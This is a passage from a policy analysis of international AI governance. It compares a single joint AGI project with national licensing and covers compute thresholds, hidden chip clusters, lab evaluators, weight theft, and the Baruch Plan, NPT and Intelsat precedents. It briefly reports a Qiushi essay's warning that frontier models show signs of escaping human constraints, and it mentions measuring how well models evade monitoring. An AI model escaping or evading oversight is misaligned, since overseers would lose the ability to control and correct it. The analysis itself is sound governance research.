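These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment might work for facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although it would be difficult at the upper end. They add that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

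The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for training runs of different sizes, assuming each chip averages a third of 10^15 operations per second.

| Size of the training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 95 years | 9.5 years | 11 months |
| 10^26 operations | 9.5 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |
| 10^25 operations | 11 months | 5 weeks | 3.5 days |
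| Would satellites find it? | Probably not | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it | Very probably |

If training a dangerous AI takes 10^27 operations, a secret project needs a huge building for most of a year, and other states have a good chance of finding it. If it takes 10^25, the project needs a building that a careful owner might conceal for five weeks. A state could also spread the work over several small sites, because engineers are getting better at training one model in many places at once. Scher and Thiergart consider this a reason to monitor even fairly small data centers.

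Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban all training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit would prohibit many more of the dangerous runs, but inspectors could not reliably detect a developer who secretly exceeded it.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Any computing threshold the negotiators chose would soon be too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the computation needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^26 after a year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in a little over three months, compared with nine and a half years today.

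Other estimates differ greatly. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60 times per year. After two years at the slowest rate, the same model would still take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At the fastest rate, it would take 2.8 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips could do in about ten days.

Some frontier models already fall below proposed compute thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. The 10^27 threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty would miss all of those models, and so would a threshold of 10^26.

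IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objects that this would burden smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he associates leading models with about 10^27 operations, a hundred times Anthropic's proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that most of Anthropic's models fall below that figure, so a threshold close to it would cover very little.

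backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a secret project could be much closer to the frontier than their designers assumed. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that it covers most of the models and perhaps not the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's best public model, might still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. On that guess, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 11 months to match it, which gives other states some time to find the cluster. But the time would shrink to about two months within a year if algorithms kept improving sixfold.

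One response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly and use tests of what models can do to set it. Repeated cuts would keep declared projects subject to the rules, but would also extend them to smaller facilities that are harder to find.

Another option is to slow down the improvement of algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that limits on computing power would do this, because researchers need to run experiments to find better methods. A single authorized project would slow progress more than licensing would, because several licensed projects would each keep looking for better methods, and any method that leaked would reduce the computing power a secret project needs. The proposal that license holders end the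 race by sharing their discoveries has the same problem, since the more widely they shared them, the less computing power a cheat would need.

Training thresholds don't cover every way to get frontier performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that developers can also get it by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Monitors could look for data centers that do unusually heavy computing of this kind, but better algorithms would make it harder to detect as well.

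Baker and colleagues infer that states cannot use compute to prevent violations forever. They would use verification to learn what the newest AI can do, so that governments could prepare defenses before others could build it. If they are right, either form of authorization would gain governments some years, and how many would depend on how fast algorithms improve.

### Measuring the model instead of the computation

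The alternative is to limit what models can do rather than how much computation goes into them. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI better. They could not get around such a limit with a better algorithm, since that would lower the loss too.

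Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own figures and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index Anthropic compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

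Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite loss by the usual measure. They think auditors would notice such an obvious trick but would have to read the company's code and data to catch subtler ones. They still support limiting pre-training perplexity as a start.

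Anthropic would combine several measures, including what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI does. These measures are closer to what rivals fear than a count of operations is, but they are harder to check from outside. Finke observes that more accurate conditions for lifting limits are generally harder to verify, and the same applies here. Under licensing, states would need the accurate measures, so they would have to give outsiders deep access to their projects. Under a sole mandate, only the one project would need such close examination. The threshold for everyone else could stay deliberately low and crude, though it would forbid some harmless models.

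### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies have begun giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR roughly the same access as its own employees, and compared them with the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

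These evaluators could see things that satellites and chip counts would not reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three quantities that outside evaluators would monitor: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The first is close to a direct measure of an intelligence recursion. An international license could require the same three figures from every project.

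The arrangements also show that a competitive company can give access to outsiders who may criticize it in public. But they are only weeks old, and the companies chose the evaluators. Admitting inspectors from a rival country, such as Chinese inspectors in San Francisco or American ones at DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou, would be very different. Redactions that protect trade secrets might also remove the information a rival government wanted, such as how much a model could speed up the development of the next one.

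Under one possible compromise, resident evaluators from the developer's own country would see everything, while foreign governments would get a short list of agreed figures and the right to investigate if the figures looked wrong. This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues and has the same weakness: Washington would have to trust evaluators whom Beijing could arrest. Whistleblower protections would help only if whistleblowers could leave the country.

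Resident evaluators would be easier to arrange at a single international project than at several national ones, because member governments would already have staff inside and each could station its own evaluators there. Governments outside the project would still depend on what it allowed those evaluators to publish.

### Theft of the model weights

A thief who copied a project's model weights would avoid most of these checks, because there would be no training run to detect. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Ordinary data centers with connections too slow to train a frontier model could still run a stolen one.

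A single international project would give spies one target, and its members could spend heavily to protect it. But its model would be more valuable to steal. A government that stole the world's only frontier model would go from having nothing comparable to having the same model, while everyone else was still obeying the ban. The project would also employ people from many countries, and any member government could ask its own citizens there to help steal the model.

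With several licensed projects, a spy could target the one with the weakest security. A license holder that stole from another would gain less than an outsider, because it would already have a similar system, and inspectors might notice if the model running in its data centers did not match the one it had declared. Theft by a terrorist group or hostile government outside the agreement would be worse, because one license holder's poor security could give the thief nearly the same capabilities as all the license holders. Each license would therefore have to set a high security standard, and other states would want to test whether the project met it.

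Theft of ideas is harder to prevent than theft of weights, because a model's weights fill many disks, while an engineer can remember a better training method and explain it in conversation. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a limit would keep finding methods they were not allowed to use, and that these could leak and speed up another developer. This risk exists under either design wherever researchers keep working.

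Inspectors could leak secrets too, since they need the model, the data and the code to repeat a training run. An interception device could also contain a hidden channel to the government that built it, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine every device and let only tiny amounts of information leave. Declaring data center locations is a smaller risk, even though an enemy could use the list to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

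Licensing would expose more secrets to rivals than a joint project would, because the inspectors would come from competitors who do not share the technology. How much a country would lose depends on how well it keeps its secrets now. In 2025, the commentator in AI Frontiers described security at American laboratories as shockingly lax. If that is still true, Chinese inspectors might learn little that Chinese spies could not already get. China would give up more by admitting American inspectors, because its laboratories are harder to spy on.

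## Whether states would accept either arrangement and keep to it

In negotiations over AI inspections, China would be in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. The United States was ahead then, and the Soviet Union was harder to spy on, so the Soviets had more to lose by letting foreigners in. Governments could not agree either to inspect one another's atomic programs or to hand the dangerous work to one international owner. Two decades later, most settled for inspected national programs. For communications satellites, the United States and its allies chose a single operator, Intelsat, and kept it for years.

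### A single owner for dangerous atomic work

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the group first looked for a system of inspection that would make national programs safe. After seven weeks, they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not make them safe.

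The main difficulty in inspecting national nuclear programs was that generating electricity and making bombs require many of the same steps. A state could run a reactor for power and divert the plutonium to weapons, so inspectors would in effect have to judge whether it intended to keep its word. Inspectors of licensed AI projects would face a similar problem, because a training run looks much the same whether its owner wants a commercial product or an advantage over other states.

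Barnard and colleagues also worried about staffing the inspections. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that capable people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." The inspectors would also fall behind the science, so they wouldn't know to look for new kinds of factory. The consultants inferred that whoever polices a field must also be among its leading researchers. This argument is even stronger for AI, where someone cheating may be hiding an algorithm instead of a factory.

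The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that enriched uranium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a mine, that would itself be a "red light," and other governments would not have to wait for proof of what the owner meant to do with the ore. Supporters of a single AI project make the same argument about large training runs outside it.

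But the Authority would have licensed nations and companies to do safer work, such as running small research reactors and power plants that used "denatured" fuel, which was treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that about half of all atomic power might be open to competition. They expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. Their plan is closer to MacAskill's draft treaty, which has a licensing clause, than to a complete monopoly.

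The whole plan depended on uranium, because nobody could build a bomb or a power plant without it and rich deposits were rare. The consultants noted that the problem would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, and very few companies can make them. But physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while the computation needed to train a given model falls perhaps sixfold a year. After several years at that rate, controlling AI through chips would be much harder.

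### What Baruch added and the Soviet Union refused

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the idea of an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous work and license the rest, but added punishments. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for offenses such as seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a license, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch's reason was that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

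Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation on science, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the veto had been a major condition of Soviet participation in the United Nations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, protested that giving it up would undermine the Security Council, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *Creating the Postwar World*. He had practical grounds for concern, since only Poland supported the Soviet Union in the commission and the other nine members leaned toward the Americans. An authority that decided by vote would probably have done what Washington wanted.

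The order of the steps was an equally serious problem. The authority's first task would have been to survey the world's uranium, which meant sending foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any bombs. According to Goldschmidt, Moscow relied on keeping the location of its factories and bases secret as protection against an American atomic attack. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the existing plants would still be on American soil and the country would be in a favorable position, but Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

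Within five days, Gromyko proposed a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months of ratification. Each country would then enforce the ban through its own criminal law. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed without being able to check that other countries were complying. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's proposal as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

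Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, notes that in August 1945 he launched a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The first Soviet reactor started running on Christmas Eve 1946. Six days later the commission approved the principles of the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

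The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence against a single project than it first appears, because Stalin might have rejected any agreement that denied him a bomb, however many operators it allowed. But his diplomats' objections would also occur to a government that sincerely wanted a deal. It would lose every vote, and it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the leading country kept its weapons. Chinese negotiators could object to a joint AI project on much the same grounds. They would have a stronger bargaining position than Gromyko did, since China is only months behind the leader and already has its own frontier developers.

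### Inspected national programs, first rejected and then adopted

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed something much closer to licensing. Every country would keep its own atomic facilities. An International Control Commission with its own staff would visit them periodically, account for the materials and investigate suspected violations. It could recommend action against a violator to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto. The Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection because it would turn into "supervision and management."

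The Western delegations rejected this plan by 9 votes to 2 in April 1948. Their reasons, which Goldschmidt helped write, were that inspectors could not stop a country from diverting material, had no effective way to find secret plants, and could not act quickly against a cheat. Moscow also insisted that the ban on bombs take effect before inspections began. The Soviet Union, which was behind, had already refused a single international owner, and now the countries that were ahead had refused inspected national programs. In both cases, much of the dispute was about which side would have to act first.

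Goldschmidt came to regret the vote, calling it "a case of the better being the enemy of the good." He doubts the two sides could have finished a treaty before the first Soviet test in 1949. But he thinks serious talks might have led to an agreement while each side had only a few bombs and the arsenals were still small enough to eliminate. He also concedes that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer only because they were sure the West would refuse it.

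Twenty years later, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took an approach much like the one the West had rejected. By February 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined, promising not to build any and accepting inspections of their civilian plants. According to Goldschmidt, the two superpowers had imposed inspections on nearly every other country without accepting them for themselves.

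The nuclear nonproliferation regime is only a partial precedent for licensing. It is good evidence that many states will keep a national program and let foreigners inspect it, but those states had given up the most dangerous work, which a licensed AI project would be doing. If Washington and Beijing followed the nuclear pattern, they might license each other with light checks and forbid everyone else to train frontier models. Other governments accepted such a bargain in the 1960s partly because they could have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. They might be slower to accept it for AI if the forbidden models were also the most profitable.

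American policy also pushed an ally into building its own bomb. In July 1946 Congress passed a law ending most atomic cooperation with other countries, and in January 1947 the British government, cut off from work it had shared in during the war, secretly decided to make nuclear weapons. A purely American AI monopoly would give the countries it shut out a similar reason to start their own programs.

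### How Intelsat got its near-monopoly

Intelsat is the main example of states accepting a single operator for an important technology. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. It launched its first satellite the next year and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

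The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat, because the founders allotted votes by expected use and Americans made the most international calls. New members would dilute that share, but the rules kept it from falling below 50.5 percent. Major decisions needed a further 12.5 points from other members. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on those decisions but not block it indefinitely. In practice most votes were unanimous, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

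The European allies considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get. The United States could have launched satellites alone. It wanted partners mainly because a system imposed by one country would have spoiled the propaganda victory it sought over the Soviet Union, and because other countries had to build or at least permit the ground stations.

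MacAskill's proposal for a nine-member AGI project relies on motives similar to those behind Intelsat. The United States has the lead, its allies cannot easily match it, and each has something the other needs. The allies would have more to bargain with than in 1964, since they control parts of the chip supply chain. But Intelsat is a poor comparison for China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and its satellites did Intelsat's members no harm. A Chinese AI project outside the agreement would be the members' main worry.

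Intelsat's near-monopoly also did not cover the armed forces, which set up their own satellite systems. The treaty that gave Intelsat its permanent form, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), let it offer specialized services such as navigation and weather observation, but not for military purposes. Members therefore did not have to trust Intelsat with their security. An AI project could not separate civilian from military uses in this way, because a model that can do any economically useful task can also do military research.

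### How it lost its privileges

The founders had agreed to the American majority only as a temporary measure. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat, the American company that had managed the satellites, had to hand over that work by 1979. The United States kept its word and gave up its majority. This is encouraging for MacAskill's plan, which also begins with an American majority and promises a renegotiation. But the United States was giving up control of telephone and television links, and it might be less willing to give up a majority in an organization that controlled superintelligence.

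The 1971 treaty also weakened Intelsat's exclusive role. The founding rules had disallowed separate satellite systems, and the United States wanted to keep that ban. The treaty still names a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system" as its aim. But a member that wanted its own system only had to consult the others first, and the assembly of member states could respond only with recommendations. Several governments went ahead, starting with domestic systems in the 1970s and continuing with regional ones such as Eutelsat in the 1980s.

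The United States then ended the arrangement it had created. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, new technology had made private competition possible, and in 1984 President Reagan determined that more competition was in the national interest. In July 1985, American regulators conditionally approved the first private rivals. They barred these companies from connecting to the public telephone network, in order to protect Intelsat from serious economic harm. PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988, and within a decade Intelsat had competitors that covered the whole world.

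GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes how Intelsat stopped being an intergovernmental organization. Competitors complained that it was immune from lawsuits and often paid no taxes, and its own managers thought that decisions among so many governments took too long. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the reason for subsidizing poorer countries to win their goodwill. In 2000 Congress passed a law calling for privatization, and the next year Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites and money to a private company.

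Intelsat was the only company or agency with global coverage for telephone and television traffic through the 1970s and into the early 1980s. That would be long enough for MacAskill, who wants at least a short monopoly on building AGI. But Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted while rivals lacked the technology and its strongest member supported it, and no rule preserved it once both conditions changed. Members of an AI project would need to write a stricter rule than Intelsat's and enforce it against the United States, which could block enforcement under the voting shares MacAskill proposes.

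### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Trump administration talks mainly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote the president boasting that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay there. His administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing and waiting periods for American companies, Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

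This attitude is an obstacle to both designs. A country cannot join a licensing scheme without a regulator that can refuse a license, and Washington has not created one. It is also unlikely to give foreign governments a third of the votes while it believes it is winning alone. The administration is restricting China's access to advanced chips, which was the reward for accepting common rules in Belfield's plan and in that of Trager and colleagues. Since November 19, American rules have required a license for advanced chips in data centers that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

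However, the administration's chip sales to China and its incident hotline with Beijing suggest that this stance is not fixed. A president who sees the contest mainly as a matter of trade and prestige may also find it easier to change course than one who believes the loser will be conquered.

Chinese officials have put more emphasis on rules. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If those standards let officials block a training run, China will have much of the national regulator that licensing requires.

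Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is useful evidence because governments in the game-theory models of the race cooperate only if they think the danger is large. Until recently, few people outside China could point to such a statement from so close to the leadership.

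Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race. They suspect that some of the people telling the story believe it and that others, particularly in the technology industry, may be exaggerating the threat. But Stalin ran a secret crash program to build an atomic bomb while his diplomats called for a ban on nuclear weapons. China could have a similar secret program despite its public statements, and outsiders have only modest means of detecting one.

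On November 23, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could include a single project, national licenses or neither. A year is very short compared with the earlier cases. The UN Atomic Energy Commission held more than 200 meetings over nearly two years before it reported that it was deadlocked. Intelsat's founders, who were friendly governments, took about two years to reach a temporary agreement and another four, from 1969 to 1973, to negotiate a permanent one and bring it into force.

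Smaller groups can reach agreement faster by demanding less. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two governments whose consent matters most to any joint authorization, although the agreement would have required almost nothing of them.

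### China's place in a single project

MacAskill would invite China to join the single project but not to found it. Under the note Forethought published, any country that provides more than 1 percent of the investment would get a seat on the board of governors, a term meant to make the invitation more attractive. With a seat, China would see the project's plans from inside, which is an advantage over watching by satellite.

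China would not get much power, however many shares it bought. If it bought all 23 points of equity on sale, the United States and the other eight founders would still hold 67 points of 100, slightly more than two-thirds. They could pass any major decision over China's objection, even if the countries outside the project could vote and all sided with China. If only members could vote, China would need the support of four of the eight founders other than the United States to block anything, and four founders can already block a decision without China. China's position would resemble Gromyko's on the atomic commission, except that China would be paying for almost a quarter of the project.

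China would also have to stop its own frontier training when it joined. If it later fell out with the founders, it would no longer be near the frontier, and the companies and most of the computers doing the project's work would be American or in allied countries. Hendrycks and colleagues reject any pursuit of a monopoly by one side, and Chinese strategists who reason in the same way would probably see a nine-country project as an American bid for dominance with foreign investors. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group removes one source of offense but does not address this fear.

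*The Baruch Plan* and the Acheson-Lilienthal report both called for spreading dangerous nuclear plants around the world, so that a country that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage over the rest. A joint AI project that China helped to found on those lines would put a frontier data center in China. The US administration now restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries, so it would have to reverse its policy to agree to that.

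The founders would also have to decide how the two powers could overrule each other. If each had a veto, as both do in the Security Council, either could stall the project. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues also gives both countries a veto, but there a stalemate only leaves a ban in place. In a joint project, a stalemate would leave an enormous investment idle and tempt whichever side thought it could go faster alone to leave. People who want slow development might not mind the delay, but the government with the lead would.

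Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that blocked the control of atomic energy. They suggest that joint research on safety might succeed even if everything else fails, and that the first step should be to bring Chinese experts into the forums where specialists already discuss AI safety. This would not require any government to give up a project or a veto, but it also would not authorize any AI project, so it would not protect data centers from sabotage.

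### Which design each power has most reason to refuse

The table sets out the main cost of each arrangement for the governments that would have to accept it.

| | A project of one bloc, led by the United States | A joint project founded with China | National licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allies get a say in major decisions and hold kill switches | Its main rival shares its secrets, its lead and its control of the result | Rivals inspect its companies, and pauses may use up its lead |
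| China | It pays for, or watches, a monopoly that it cannot block | It stops its own program before it knows whether the joint one will last | Foreigners inspect its laboratories, and it may stay in second place |
| American allies | They depend on a partner with a majority of ordinary votes | The two largest members may settle everything between them | A license has little value to a country without a frontier developer |

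Washington would clearly find a joint project with China the hardest arrangement to accept, because the United States would have to share its lead. Beijing has most reason to refuse a project run by one bloc. Neither government welcomes licensing, but it would not require either to hand its best systems to an organization that the other might dominate, so both are probably more likely to sign a licensing agreement than one for a single project.

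Licensing would leave most US allies as customers, with no more influence than they have today, so Japan or Germany might well prefer an "Intelsat for AGI" in which they could block major decisions. But they would then be helping to build the arrangement that China has most reason to attack.

American negotiators would probably repeat their objection of 1948, that inspectors of national programs could not find secret plants or act quickly against a cheat. That weakness remains, since a careful owner might hide a fairly large cluster of chips. The difference is that in 1948 the United States thought it could do without an agreement for years. Officials disbelieved or forgot the scientists' estimate that the Soviet Union would need only three to six years to build a first bomb, and the Soviet test came about 16 months after the 1948 vote. If an American government thought today's lead was as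 safe as officials thought theirs was in 1948, it would have little reason to accept imperfect checks.

### What remains if an arrangement breaks down

Barnard and colleagues wanted a plan that would leave each nation reasonably secure even if it failed, and governments will probably judge an AI agreement in the same way. Licensing does well on this test because, if the agreement collapsed, each license holder would still have its chips, staff and latest model, and the two sides would resume the race from about where they had stopped. States can therefore join without making their future depend on the agreement. But they can also leave with little loss, so every dispute about inspections would involve the threat of withdrawal.

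A single project would be harder to leave because its members would have closed their own frontier programs. If it broke up, the state that held the machines and the engineers would be far ahead. States that foresaw this would be tempted to keep a secret program in reserve. Barnard and colleagues described the same problem in 1946, warning that one nation's suspicion of another is itself a strong incentive to start illicit work.

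Their remedy was to spread the plants around, which would work less well for AI. After seizing a plutonium plant, a country would still have needed months to build a bomb, and its neighbors could have used that time to start making bombs in their own plants. A country that seized a data center with a finished model inside would have the model the same day. The others could match it only if each of their sites already held a complete copy that could run without the other sites. MacAskill's suggestion to split the weights among the founders is meant to prevent any of them from holding such a copy. Members would have to choose between making the model hard to abuse and making sure that everyone still had a working model if the project broke up.

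Neither arrangement would bind a great power that thought its survival was at stake. Goldschmidt reached that conclusion about nuclear weapons after working on them for four decades, and there is no reason to expect AI agreements to hold better. A more ordinary danger is that a state changes its policy. When the United States turned against Intelsat's monopoly in 1984, the other members lost some revenue but got cheaper calls. If the United States turned against an AGI monopoly in the same way, governments that had dismantled their own programs might need a year or more to rebuild them.
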